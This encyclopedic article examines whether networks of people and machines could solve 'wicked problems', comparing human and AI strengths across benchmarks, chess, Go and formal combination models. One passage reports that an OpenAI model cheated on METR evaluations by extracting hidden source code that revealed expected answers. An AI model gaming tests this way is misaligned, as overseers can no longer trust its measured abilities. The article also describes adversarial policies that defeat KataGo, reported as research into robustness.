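# Hybrid human-machine superintelligence

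## The proposal and where it came from

Hybrid human-machine superintelligence is the proposal to solve problems beyond human ability by joining many people and machines in one network linked to the physical world. People and machines would make up for each other's weaknesses. People would do a necessary part of the work, whereas an autonomous superintelligence would be a machine system that works, decides and improves itself without needing anyone. Pietro Michelucci, director of the Human Computation Institute in the United States, and Janis Dickinson, then director of citizen science at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, argued for such networks in the journal *Science* around the start of 2016. Since December 2025, the AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster have argued for a related goal, which they call co-superintelligence.

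Michelucci described his idea to the journalist Victoria Turk in *'Human Computation' Could Save the World Without the Risks of AI*. He imagined a version of SimCity, the video game in which a player runs a simulated city, that was a thousand times more detailed and connected to live sensors over the internet. People would test solutions in the model and apply the ones that worked in the real world. An engineer, for instance, could explain how an engine works and leave a running simulation of it in the system. Other people could then enter chemical descriptions of new fuel mixtures and see how the engine runs on them. Contributors would range from schoolchildren to working scientists to retirees, and algorithms would keep circulating their ideas for evaluation and revision. Michelucci called this system, which nobody had yet built, a "dynamic Wikipedia".

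### How high the bar is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is clear enough for a single machine, but for a network of people it does not specify which humans to compare against. If the standard is one person, many large companies would count as superintelligences, because a large company with its computers already outperforms one person at a great many tasks, from designing an aircraft to running a payroll.

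*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Roughly, the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field, who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must also do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report specifies a year because better tools make people more capable, so a human standard without a date would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and handing it the task.

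Experts in 2010 had computers, search engines and Wikipedia. So the collective to beat is already a combination of people and machines, and a hybrid network deserves the name only if it does far better than combinations of the ordinary kind. (Genewein and colleagues write about artificial systems, so a network with people inside would not count as superintelligence in their sense. The height of the bar carries over; the label does not.)

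They also consider a stricter "human obsolescence" definition, on which a machine is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because it wrongly suggests that people are superfluous, when somebody must still use the machine to produce things that people find worthwhile. The same comparison makes a good test for a hybrid, because people are part of the network's intelligence only if its performance falls when they leave. A network could pass this test one year and fail it a few years later because its machines had improved.

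### From wicked problems to a network

Michelucci (2016) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Human Computation and Convergence*, a handbook chapter he drafted in 2015. He begins by arguing that organisms survive by predicting what their surroundings will do, and that they learn when a prediction fails. A better predictive model helps an organism survive in a wider range of circumstances. Human brains hold the most advanced models known, and people have used them to invent technologies powerful enough to cause problems that no individual mind can solve, such as climate change, pandemic disease and geopolitical conflict.

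Michelucci classes these as "wicked problems", a term he takes from 1973 work by the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. A wicked problem has no fixed formulation, because each way of stating it depends on an approach to solving it, and nobody knows all the approaches. It also has no end point, so any solution has to keep adapting. It involves several systems, so a remedy for one may damage another, as when an ecological measure upsets financial markets. Dickinson, in Live Science's *Computers Plus Crowds Could Tackle World's Toughest Problems*, attributed the difficulty to many interacting parts, unpredictability, and ignorance of how the parts feed back on each other. The standard example in the publicity around the *Science* article was disaster relief, where the money donors send after an earthquake or a flood leads to corruption.

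The argument is that wicked problems call for an intellectual faculty more advanced than the human one, meaning better predictive models of the world and the capacity to use them. Biological evolution is far too slow to supply this faculty, so it will have to come from technology.

One way is to build a superintelligent machine and let it solve the problems. Michelucci describes how some supporters at the time expected to do this, which was to map the human connectome (the complete wiring of the brain's neurons), copy it in hardware and software, and wait until processors could outperform the brain. He objects that expert forecasts for such a machine ranged from a few years away to beyond 2100, and some of the damage might be irreversible before one was built. He adds that a wiring map may not be enough to explain thought, because cells other than neurons take part in the brain's signalling.

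The point about brain cells has lost most of its force because it is an argument against copying the brain, and the progress that Genewein and colleagues chart came from more spending on hardware, better chips, and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The point about timing still holds, but less strongly. Genewein and colleagues think human-level general AI may come within the next decade or less, though they allow that progress could stall. It was reasonable in 2015 to expect a hybrid to arrive well before a superintelligent machine, but in 2026 it is unclear which would come first.

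Michelucci's alternative is to put human thinking directly into a distributed information-processing network. The field that studies this is human computation, which he defines as the design and analysis of information-processing systems in which people take part as computational elements. Some human computation happens without a designer. Markets pool the judgements of traders, for example, and researchers have improved influenza forecasts with counts of flu-related Google searches. Most of the research, however, concerns systems designed for a purpose. In *The power of crowds*, Michelucci and Dickinson (2016) credit the term to the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and use it more narrowly, for distributed systems that combine people and computers on tasks that neither can do alone.

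Their leading example is reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated visitors. Users typed the words in a distorted image, which showed that they were human and also transcribed scraps of old print that software had failed to read. By their count, 100 million people a day used it, and the system had digitised 13 million articles from the archives of *The New York Times*. Whether reCAPTCHA meets the narrower definition depends on how well machines can read such images. In 2015 Michelucci wrote that people found this easier than machines did. Once software reads the images as well as people do, the task no longer requires both, and the users are only supplying free labour.

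The same caution applies to the list of strengths on which he bases his case for combining people and machines. His 2015 table credits machines with counting, precision, objectivity, calculation, storage, data integrity and the execution of processes, and people with inference, visual perception, language, abstraction, knowledge of the world, social and cultural awareness, and creativity. The list of human strengths is the part that goes out of date as machines improve, and language and visual perception have done so fastest.

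The hybrid was attractive in 2016 because work could start at once. The basic technical infrastructure existed, and where an algorithm hit a step that no computer could do, the designer could send that step to a person. "In a way, human computation is like cheating at artificial intelligence," Michelucci told Turk. But the systems that already worked this way mostly relied on microtasks, small pieces of a larger job that one person finishes in seconds or minutes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can humans and machines work together to tackle 'wicked' challenges?* quotes Michelucci and Dickinson's judgement that microtasking alone "is inadequate for addressing wicked problems". Such problems change while people work on them, and nobody can split them into independent pieces whose answers add up. Michelucci and Dickinson proposed a workspace in which a computer takes in one person's contribution,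 processes it, and passes it straight to someone else to improve or to analyse in a different way.

Michelucci and Dickinson's article is two pages long, and neither its subtitle nor its abstract contains the word "superintelligence". In the abstract they describe the potential to develop systems that can "model and address" wicked problems, which is a much weaker claim. The word appears in the headline of Neuroscience News' announcement of the article, *Human-Machine Superintelligence Can Solve the World's Most Dire Problems*, but not in its text. The announcement names Michelucci's institute as its source. Michelucci comes closer to the idea in his chapter, where he considers a "hybrid cognitive architecture", a software model of the mind in which people or groups of people replace some of the specialised parts. He supposes that "superhuman collective intelligence" may need entirely new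 architectures. In the closing pages he discusses a planetary system that might become conscious, which he presents as speculation. The ambition was real, but the claim that people and machines *can* reach superintelligence together is based on a headline and some conjecture.

Two steps in the argument look weak. First, Michelucci's examples of success are tasks such as transcribing text, sorting images and folding proteins, where somebody can say what a right answer looks like. Nobody can do that for climate policy, so success on these tasks is little evidence that the approach would work there. Second, Michelucci assumes that wicked problems persist because people lack intellect, but some persist because people want different things. Two governments could have a far better forecast of what would follow from a border settlement and still want different borders. A network that includes millions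 of people might help with such disagreements, or it might bring those disagreements into the network. Michelucci offers little on this beyond the expectation that mass collaboration will somehow embed values in policy.

### Forerunners

Most of these ideas are much older than 2016. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to think together in real time, when a programmer might wait a week for an answer. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his own working hours. He found, from what he admitted was a sample of one, that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He concluded that machines should take over the clerical work, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses, judged the results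 and handled the rare cases for which the machine had no routine. He also foresaw a network of "thinking centers", connected to one another and to their users by communication lines.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that in the distant future machines alone would do the thinking, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines could do much military problem-solving by themselves by 1980. That left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Michelucci describes people and machines becoming ever more entangled, and gives no date at which people would stop being involved.

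Licklider also did not count every combination of people and machines as a symbiosis. In some large control systems of his day, the operators mainly did what engineers had tried and failed to automate, and he called these systems "semi-automatic". Michelucci describes human computation in much the same way, with the designer taking an AI algorithm and giving the hard part to a human. By Licklider's standard, reCAPTCHA is a semi-automatic system. The "dynamic Wikipedia" would be closer to a symbiosis, since people there would frame the questions and build on each other's answers.

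In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) raised the same worry as Michelucci did half a century later, that human problems were becoming more urgent and that their complexity was growing faster than population or output. Unlike Michelucci, he thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and methods, and he expected a gain in any one of these to lead to gains in the others. His opening illustration is an architect who designs a building at a screen while a computer "clerk" draws the views, does the calculations and works out when the sun will glare off a window into drivers' eyes. This is augmentation in the sense that the person does better with the machine than without it. The architect can pass the files to a builder or a client, who may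 add notes, but the example centres on one professional using one machine. If Engelbart was right about what limits people, wicked problems may call for better working methods rather than a new kind of mind.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought superhuman intelligence into the proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways it might arise: computers that are superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users; interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human brain. He grouped networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification" and thought this was very likely an easier road than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, and he wanted local networks that would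 turn a working group into a "combination organism". Of all his suggestions, he thought the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing fastest.

In the essay, Vinge also asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. The same question applies to putting very many human minds side by side. The answer presumably depends on how the network joins them, which is why Michelucci looked to new architectures for anything superhuman.

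Bostrom gives the idea about three pages, under the heading "Networks and organizations". The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* describe it as the gradual enhancement of networks and organisations that link human minds with one another and with "various artifacts and bots". The gains so far are language, writing, printing and better ways of organising work. Bostrom calls the possible end result collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Since "any current cognitive system" includes today's companies and research fields, his standard for a network is nearly as high as the one Genewein and colleagues set.

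### Hybrid intelligence and two near neighbours

In the years after the *Science* article, researchers in information systems gave the combination a formal definition. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, define hybrid intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, with better results than either could have reached separately, and with each side continuously learning from the other. They spell out three conditions:

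- People and machines perform the task collectively, so that what one does depends on what the other does. Their goals need not always agree, as when a person trains a game-playing program by using tactics meant to defeat it.
- The combination achieves something that no member could have achieved without the others. Dellermann and colleagues see here the difference from most human-in-the-loop machine learning, in which people label data or correct a model.
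- The whole system improves over time, and so does each part. An evaluation therefore has to measure what the people and the machines have learned as well as the joint result.

They distinguish hybrid intelligence, which combines different kinds of members, from collective intelligence, which usually refers to large groups of similar members, such as a crowd of people or a school of fish. Their main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned from the moves of human experts and then beat world-class players with moves that changed how professionals play. AlphaGo is an excellent example of humans and machines learning from each other, but it does not show that the two achieve more together than either does alone, because it played its matches without human help.

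Hybrid intelligence has less demanding requirements than hybrid superintelligence. A doctor and a diagnostic program in one clinic could meet all three conditions. The superintelligent version must meet the high standard across virtually all domains, and it needs a network to do so. In the late 2010s, Dellermann and colleagues presented hybrid intelligence as the likely division of labour "in the next decades" because they judged that general AI was still a long way off.

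The proposal differs from a brain-computer interface, a device that connects one person's nervous system directly to a computer, though people sometimes confuse the two. Vinge listed intimate interfaces and networks separately, and Bostrom discusses them under separate headings. An interface makes its wearer more capable even if nobody else is connected, whereas a hybrid network gains ability from how its members' contributions fit together, and any single contributor may be no cleverer than before. Michelucci mentions neural implants among the technologies that could draw people and machines closer, so an implant might one day be a way into such a network, but the systems he describes need only a web browser or a phone.

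A hybrid can also be confused with an AI system that does the work and then asks a person to approve it. Approval can matter a great deal for safety and is one way to keep people in control of the goals, but it does not by itself make the person part of the problem-solving. The arrangement is at least the beginning of a hybrid if the results would get worse without the reviewer, because the reviewer catches errors the machine would have let through or sends the work back with a better idea. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on the results.

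## What people and machines each do better

A hybrid network needs people and machines to have different strengths. In 2016 it seemed clear that machines processed data faster and people were better at everything from "simple pattern recognition to creative abstraction", as Neuroscience News put it. Machines are still faster, but they have caught up with the human strengths at very different rates, so each one needs to be checked separately.

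### Images and mathematics

Simple pattern recognition was a doubtful item even when the *Science* article appeared. ImageNet is a test in which software sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reported that a trained person failed to name the right category in five guesses for 5.1 per cent of the images. In December 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, got the error down to 3.57 per cent with a neural network. (The human figure comes from one man, who had to learn to tell more than a hundred breeds of dog apart, so it is a poor measure of human sight.)

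Machines had also learned to read the distorted text of reCAPTCHA, Michelucci and Dickinson's leading example. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google, which ran reCAPTCHA, reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* (2013) that their software read the hardest category of these puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy. By Michelucci and Dickinson's definition, reCAPTCHA had probably stopped being human computation two years before they praised it. Later versions asked users to pick out the squares that contained, say, a traffic light. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved all of those automatically in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024).

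People stayed ahead of machines at abstraction for longer. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems by professional mathematicians. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*.

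The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. A high score is good evidence that a system can solve hard problems posed by others, but no evidence that it can come up with worthwhile problems itself.

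Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge achieved a far bigger result by proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He adds that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. One newsletter is weak evidence for a claim this large. If the claim is right, the argument for hybrids depends on how much of the proof needed Alpoge.

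### Learning an unfamiliar environment

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, which people had always done better than machines. The test is a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to press keys to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

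The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an AI system takes *a* actions, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reported that humans could solve 100 per cent of the games while the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent.

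An individual player does much worse than the human figure of 100 per cent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could keep any game that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

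In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on a private set and published two scores, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The scores differ because of the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories so that earlier lessons stayed available. Without these features, a model has to work out much of the game again at every turn.

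The standard score allows a fair ranking of models, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent an earlier model scored on the standard harness. The higher score seems fairer for comparison with people, because human testers kept their memories between moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 per cent of levels. People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run works out at roughly $340 per game.

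ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but that difference lasted about six months. The foundation does not regard Astra as a general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Even so, designers of a hybrid network could no longer assume that people would learn faster than machines in an unfamiliar setting.

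### Long tasks and judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete on its own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A system with a one-hour horizon has that chance on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

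METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reportedly found that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This summary of the main finding comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which takes it from The Information.

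This number should be treated with caution. When METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Michelucci's 2015 table credited machines with objectivity and data integrity, a description that fits a database but not a model that looks up the answers.

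Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in its own research without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Completing about half of such tasks is still far short of completing half of week-long ones. The gap between benchmarks and real work is also large at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. METR's chart gives four hours for a leading model of early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

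Machines do worst on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is the best recent evidence that people are better at choosing worthwhile questions, though it relies on one organisation's judgement of what is useful.

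*ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation for the human lead in judgement. It argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if their training has covered the relevant knowledge and the field supplies an exact signal of whether an answer is right. Mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. They can't do this for a research direction whose value won't be clear for ten years. If this explanation is correct, the human lead will last until someone finds a way to train models without such a signal, and nobody knows how long that will take.

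### Local knowledge and physical skill

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), wrote about knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine in a factory is idle. People have this knowledge because of where they are, and a well-placed sensor can sometimes supply it instead. Tacit knowledge, such as a mechanic's ability to hear that something is wrong with an engine, is harder to replace because the person who has it cannot fully put it into words.

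Machines can probably match experts in some kinds of specialist knowledge once someone has collected the relevant records. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* relays results from Partly, a car-repair software company that tested how well AI models identify the exact variant of a car. The best general model was right for 4 cars in 20. Partly's own model, trained on licensed manufacturers' data, was right for 19 in 20, while expert reviewers got 18 of 250 wrong at the first attempt. Partly was advertising its own product, but it is plausible that the general models did worse because they lacked the records. It would be much harder to train a machine on knowledge that nobody has recorded.

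Michelucci's table omits physical skill, though a network linked to the physical world depends on it. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the software that won a contest of 50 simulated household tasks. The software scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. The organisers had made the training examples by having people steer the same simulated robots through the tasks, so the robot's body could do the work and the software fell short. That was in December 2025, and robotics is moving quickly.

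| Ability | Claim in 2016 | Latest measurement | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | People | September 2024: Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer's software solved 100% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles | Machines, for set categories |
| Mathematics | Machines at calculation, people at abstraction | September 2026: 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to Entrepreneur | Machines, on problems with checkable answers |
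| Learning an unfamiliar environment | People, by implication | September 2026: Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize | Machines in small closed games; people on cost |
| Long unsupervised work | None | November 2026: horizon of about a working week at 50% success, according to Faisal; October 2026: 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Machines in speed on tidy software tasks; people in reliability on messy ones |
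| Choosing worthwhile questions | People | November 2026: METR's staff found 0 AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America | People |
| Local and tacit knowledge | People | Late 2026: 95% for a specialised model and 20% for the best general one at identifying cars, according to FenderBender; no good measure of tacit knowledge | People, except where records exist |
| Physical skill | None | December 2025: 26% for Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak's software on simulated housework | People |

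Some rows have stronger evidence than others. The rows for mathematics and unfamiliar environments come from tests with hundreds of levels or very hard problems, while the row for choosing questions depends on one set of judges.

A hybrid would benefit if different tasks were hard for people and machines. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC tests, reports that the tasks that are hard for people are not the ones that are hard for AI systems. Each can therefore contribute something, but only while the machine still fails at a fair number of tasks.

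### Chess

Chess best shows what happens to the human contribution after machines overtake people, because players have competed with computer assistance since 1998. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the year before. In 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called "advanced chess", with a computer beside each man. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but that the match with computers ended 3–3. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Both men presumably played better than they would have unaided, which is augmentation. The match could not show whether they played better than the computers would have alone, because no computer played alone.

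The 2005 freestyle tournament on the website Playchess was a better test, since grandmasters, computers and any mixture of the two could enter. Kasparov writes that Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament. He thinks they beat stronger players and stronger machines because they worked well with their programs, skillfully directing them to look deeper into particular positions. Their win is an example of complementarity, although one tournament contains few games.

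Human help seems to have remained useful for about another decade. Kevin Kelly, in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014), reports that at that year's Freestyle Battle teams of people and computers won 53 games and engines (chess programs) playing alone won 42. These totals are only a rough guide without knowing how many games each side played and on what hardware. Engines then improved a great deal. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to it.

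In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. They can still choose openings that lead to unbalanced positions, decide which lines the engine should analyze, and spot blocked positions that it misjudges. By the early 2020s, almost every game at the top level ended in a draw. This may mean that people no longer add anything. It may also mean that chess is a draw with good play on both sides, so once engines stop making losing mistakes, even a real human contribution can't change the result.

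The evidence does not show exactly when human help stopped improving engine play. Finding the date would take many games between an engine alone and the same engine, on the same hardware, with a person who could overrule it. Somewhere between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s is a reasonable guess. People were still improving machine play at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps seventeen or more. Licklider had allowed fifteen years for his symbiosis as a whole. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the period may be longer in fields that have neither.

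### Go

In Go, people found a way to beat programs that were far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to defeat KataGo, one of the best Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat it. It exploited KataGo's errors in evaluating the safety of certain large groups of stones that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program in early 2023 with no computer help during play.

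A system can therefore be better than everyone on average and still make a mistake that a moderately good player would see. This supports keeping a different kind of mind in the network. The case for including people in particular is weaker, because a machine found the flaw by playing a huge number of games, and people then understood it well enough to use it themselves. No one has shown that human supervision improves KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, who seldom create such positions.

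KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The defences worked against some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the original attack.

### Ability and standing

Even if machines eventually lead in every row of the table, some reasons for involving people will remain, because those reasons depend on standing, meaning a person's position in relation to a decision, rather than on ability. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even though the patient usually knows less about surgery. Software that perfectly predicted the patient's answer would not have obtained that consent.

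Accountability works in a similar way, but it is easier to transfer. An engineer who signs off a bridge can lose her licence if it falls, and a minister can lose an election. The law could hold the company that runs a machine accountable, and one day perhaps the machine itself. But people whose interests are at stake cannot transfer that position to anyone else. If a flood plan puts a village under water, the villagers lose their homes however good the plan was. Machines might come to have interests of their own, which would give them standing too without taking away anyone else's.

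Most of the 2016 case would fail in that situation, because its central claim was that each side makes up for the other's weaknesses. A version based on cost might survive, since people could still do useful work if machine time were scarce, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still do better to spend her time on legal work and leave the typing to him. But copying software is faster than training a person, so this argument gets weaker as computing gets cheaper. Local knowledge would also keep some value, at least where sensors are absent or unwanted.

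The argument from standing is sound, but it supports something narrower than hybrid superintelligence. Consent makes a decision legitimate without making the network any better at working out what to do, so the villagers could have a veto over a plan that a machine had drawn up alone. Their consent would be a necessary part of solving the problem only if solving it required agreement, as it does for some wicked problems. Two governments that dispute a border, for example, have no settlement until both accept one, and a machine that had found the ideal line would still have to persuade them.

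## When a combination beats its best member

A team achieves complementarity when it does better than its best member working alone. Different strengths are not enough, because somebody has to combine the contributions, and a poor method can produce a worse result than either member alone. Whether a team can beat its best member also depends on how accurate each member is and on error correlation, the degree to which members err on the same cases and in the same direction.

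### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a person and a machine both estimate how high a river will rise tomorrow. Both are unbiased, so their errors average zero over many days. Let s_H and s_M be the spreads (standard deviations) of the person's and the machine's errors. The variance is the square of the spread, and a lower variance means better estimates. Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if knowing the person's error doesn't help predict the machine's, and 1 if the two always rise and fall together.

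The team gives the person's estimate a weight w and the machine's estimate the remaining 1 − w. The variance of the combined estimate is

V = w²·s_H² + (1 − w)²·s_M² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·s_H·s_M

Error correlation enters through the last term, which disappears when r is 0. To find the best weight, multiply out the brackets and collect the powers of w:

V = D·w² − 2·N·w + s_M²

Here D stands for s_H² + s_M² − 2·r·s_H·s_M, and N stands for s_M² − r·s_H·s_M. Completing the square gives

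V = D·(w − N/D)² + s_M² − N²/D

A square is never negative, so V is lowest when w equals N/D. Written out in full, the best weight on the person is

w = (s_M² − r·s_H·s_M) / (s_H² + s_M² − 2·r·s_H·s_M)

and the variance that remains is s_M² − N²/D.

If a person's errors have twice the spread of the machine's (s_H = 2 and s_M = 1) and the errors are uncorrelated, then N is 1 and D is 5. The person gets a weight of 0.2, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, a fifth lower than the machine's 1, even though the person is a much worse forecaster. But with equal weights, the variance would be (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the machine alone.

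If r is instead 0.5, N becomes 1 − 0.5·2·1 = 0. The best weight on the person is then 0, even though the person is just as accurate as before.

In general, the person gets a positive weight only if r is below s_M/s_H. This limit falls as the machine improves. If the machine's spread falls to 0.2 while the person's stays at 2, the correlation has to be below 0.1. Even with no correlation, the person's best weight is about 1 per cent, and including them reduces the variance by only about 1 per cent, which may not be worth their time. The correlation could also change as the machine improves. It might fall if the machine's remaining mistakes are ones no person would make, or rise if the machine fails only on cases that everyone gets wrong.

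Above the ceiling, the formula gives the person's estimate a negative weight. At r = 0.8 the weight is −1/3 and the variance is 0.8, the same as with uncorrelated errors. This works because the two share a source of error that affects the person more. If the person's estimate is higher than the machine's, both are probably too high, so the team should go below the machine's estimate. The negative weight is risky because a team that used it when the true correlation was 0 would have a variance of about 2.2.

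*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies the case where people do not know how accurate the machine is. A scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast a hundred experiments and compare its forecasts with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder assume normally distributed errors for their main results. If the scientist knows all the correlations, she can benefit from any information in the machine's forecasts that her own do not already contain. If she does not know how closely the machine's forecasts track the truth, she can still guarantee herself a gain, provided they track it at least a little and the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better machine or a less accurate scientist, which Byun and Wilder see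 as a move towards automation. The guaranteed gain is over the person alone, so it covers only augmentation.

### Choosing between two answers

If a person answers yes and a machine answers no, the team usually has to pick one of them. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the chances gives four outcomes:

- Both are right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of cases.
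- Only the machine is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent.
- Only the person is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent.
- Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent.

The human and the machine are both right in 72 per cent of cases. The machine alone is right in 18 per cent and the human alone in 8 per cent, so they disagree in 26 per cent. If the team picks the right side in a share q of these disagreements, its accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26·q. To beat the machine's 0.90, q has to exceed 0.18/0.26, or just over 69 per cent. A team that always picked the right side would be right in 98 per cent of cases.

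Always siding with the machine is right in 69 per cent of disagreements. To do better, whoever chooses needs to know something about the particular case, not only which member is more accurate on average.

Correlated errors make it harder for a person and a machine together to beat the better of the two. If the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, independent errors would leave both wrong in 2 per cent of cases. If both are wrong in 6 per cent instead, only the person is right in 4 per cent and only the machine in 14 per cent. The team then has to pick correctly in 78 per cent of disagreements to match the machine alone, and perfect choices would bring its accuracy to just 94 per cent. A more accurate machine is also harder to beat. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the team needs to pick correctly in about 96 per cent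 of disagreements to match it.

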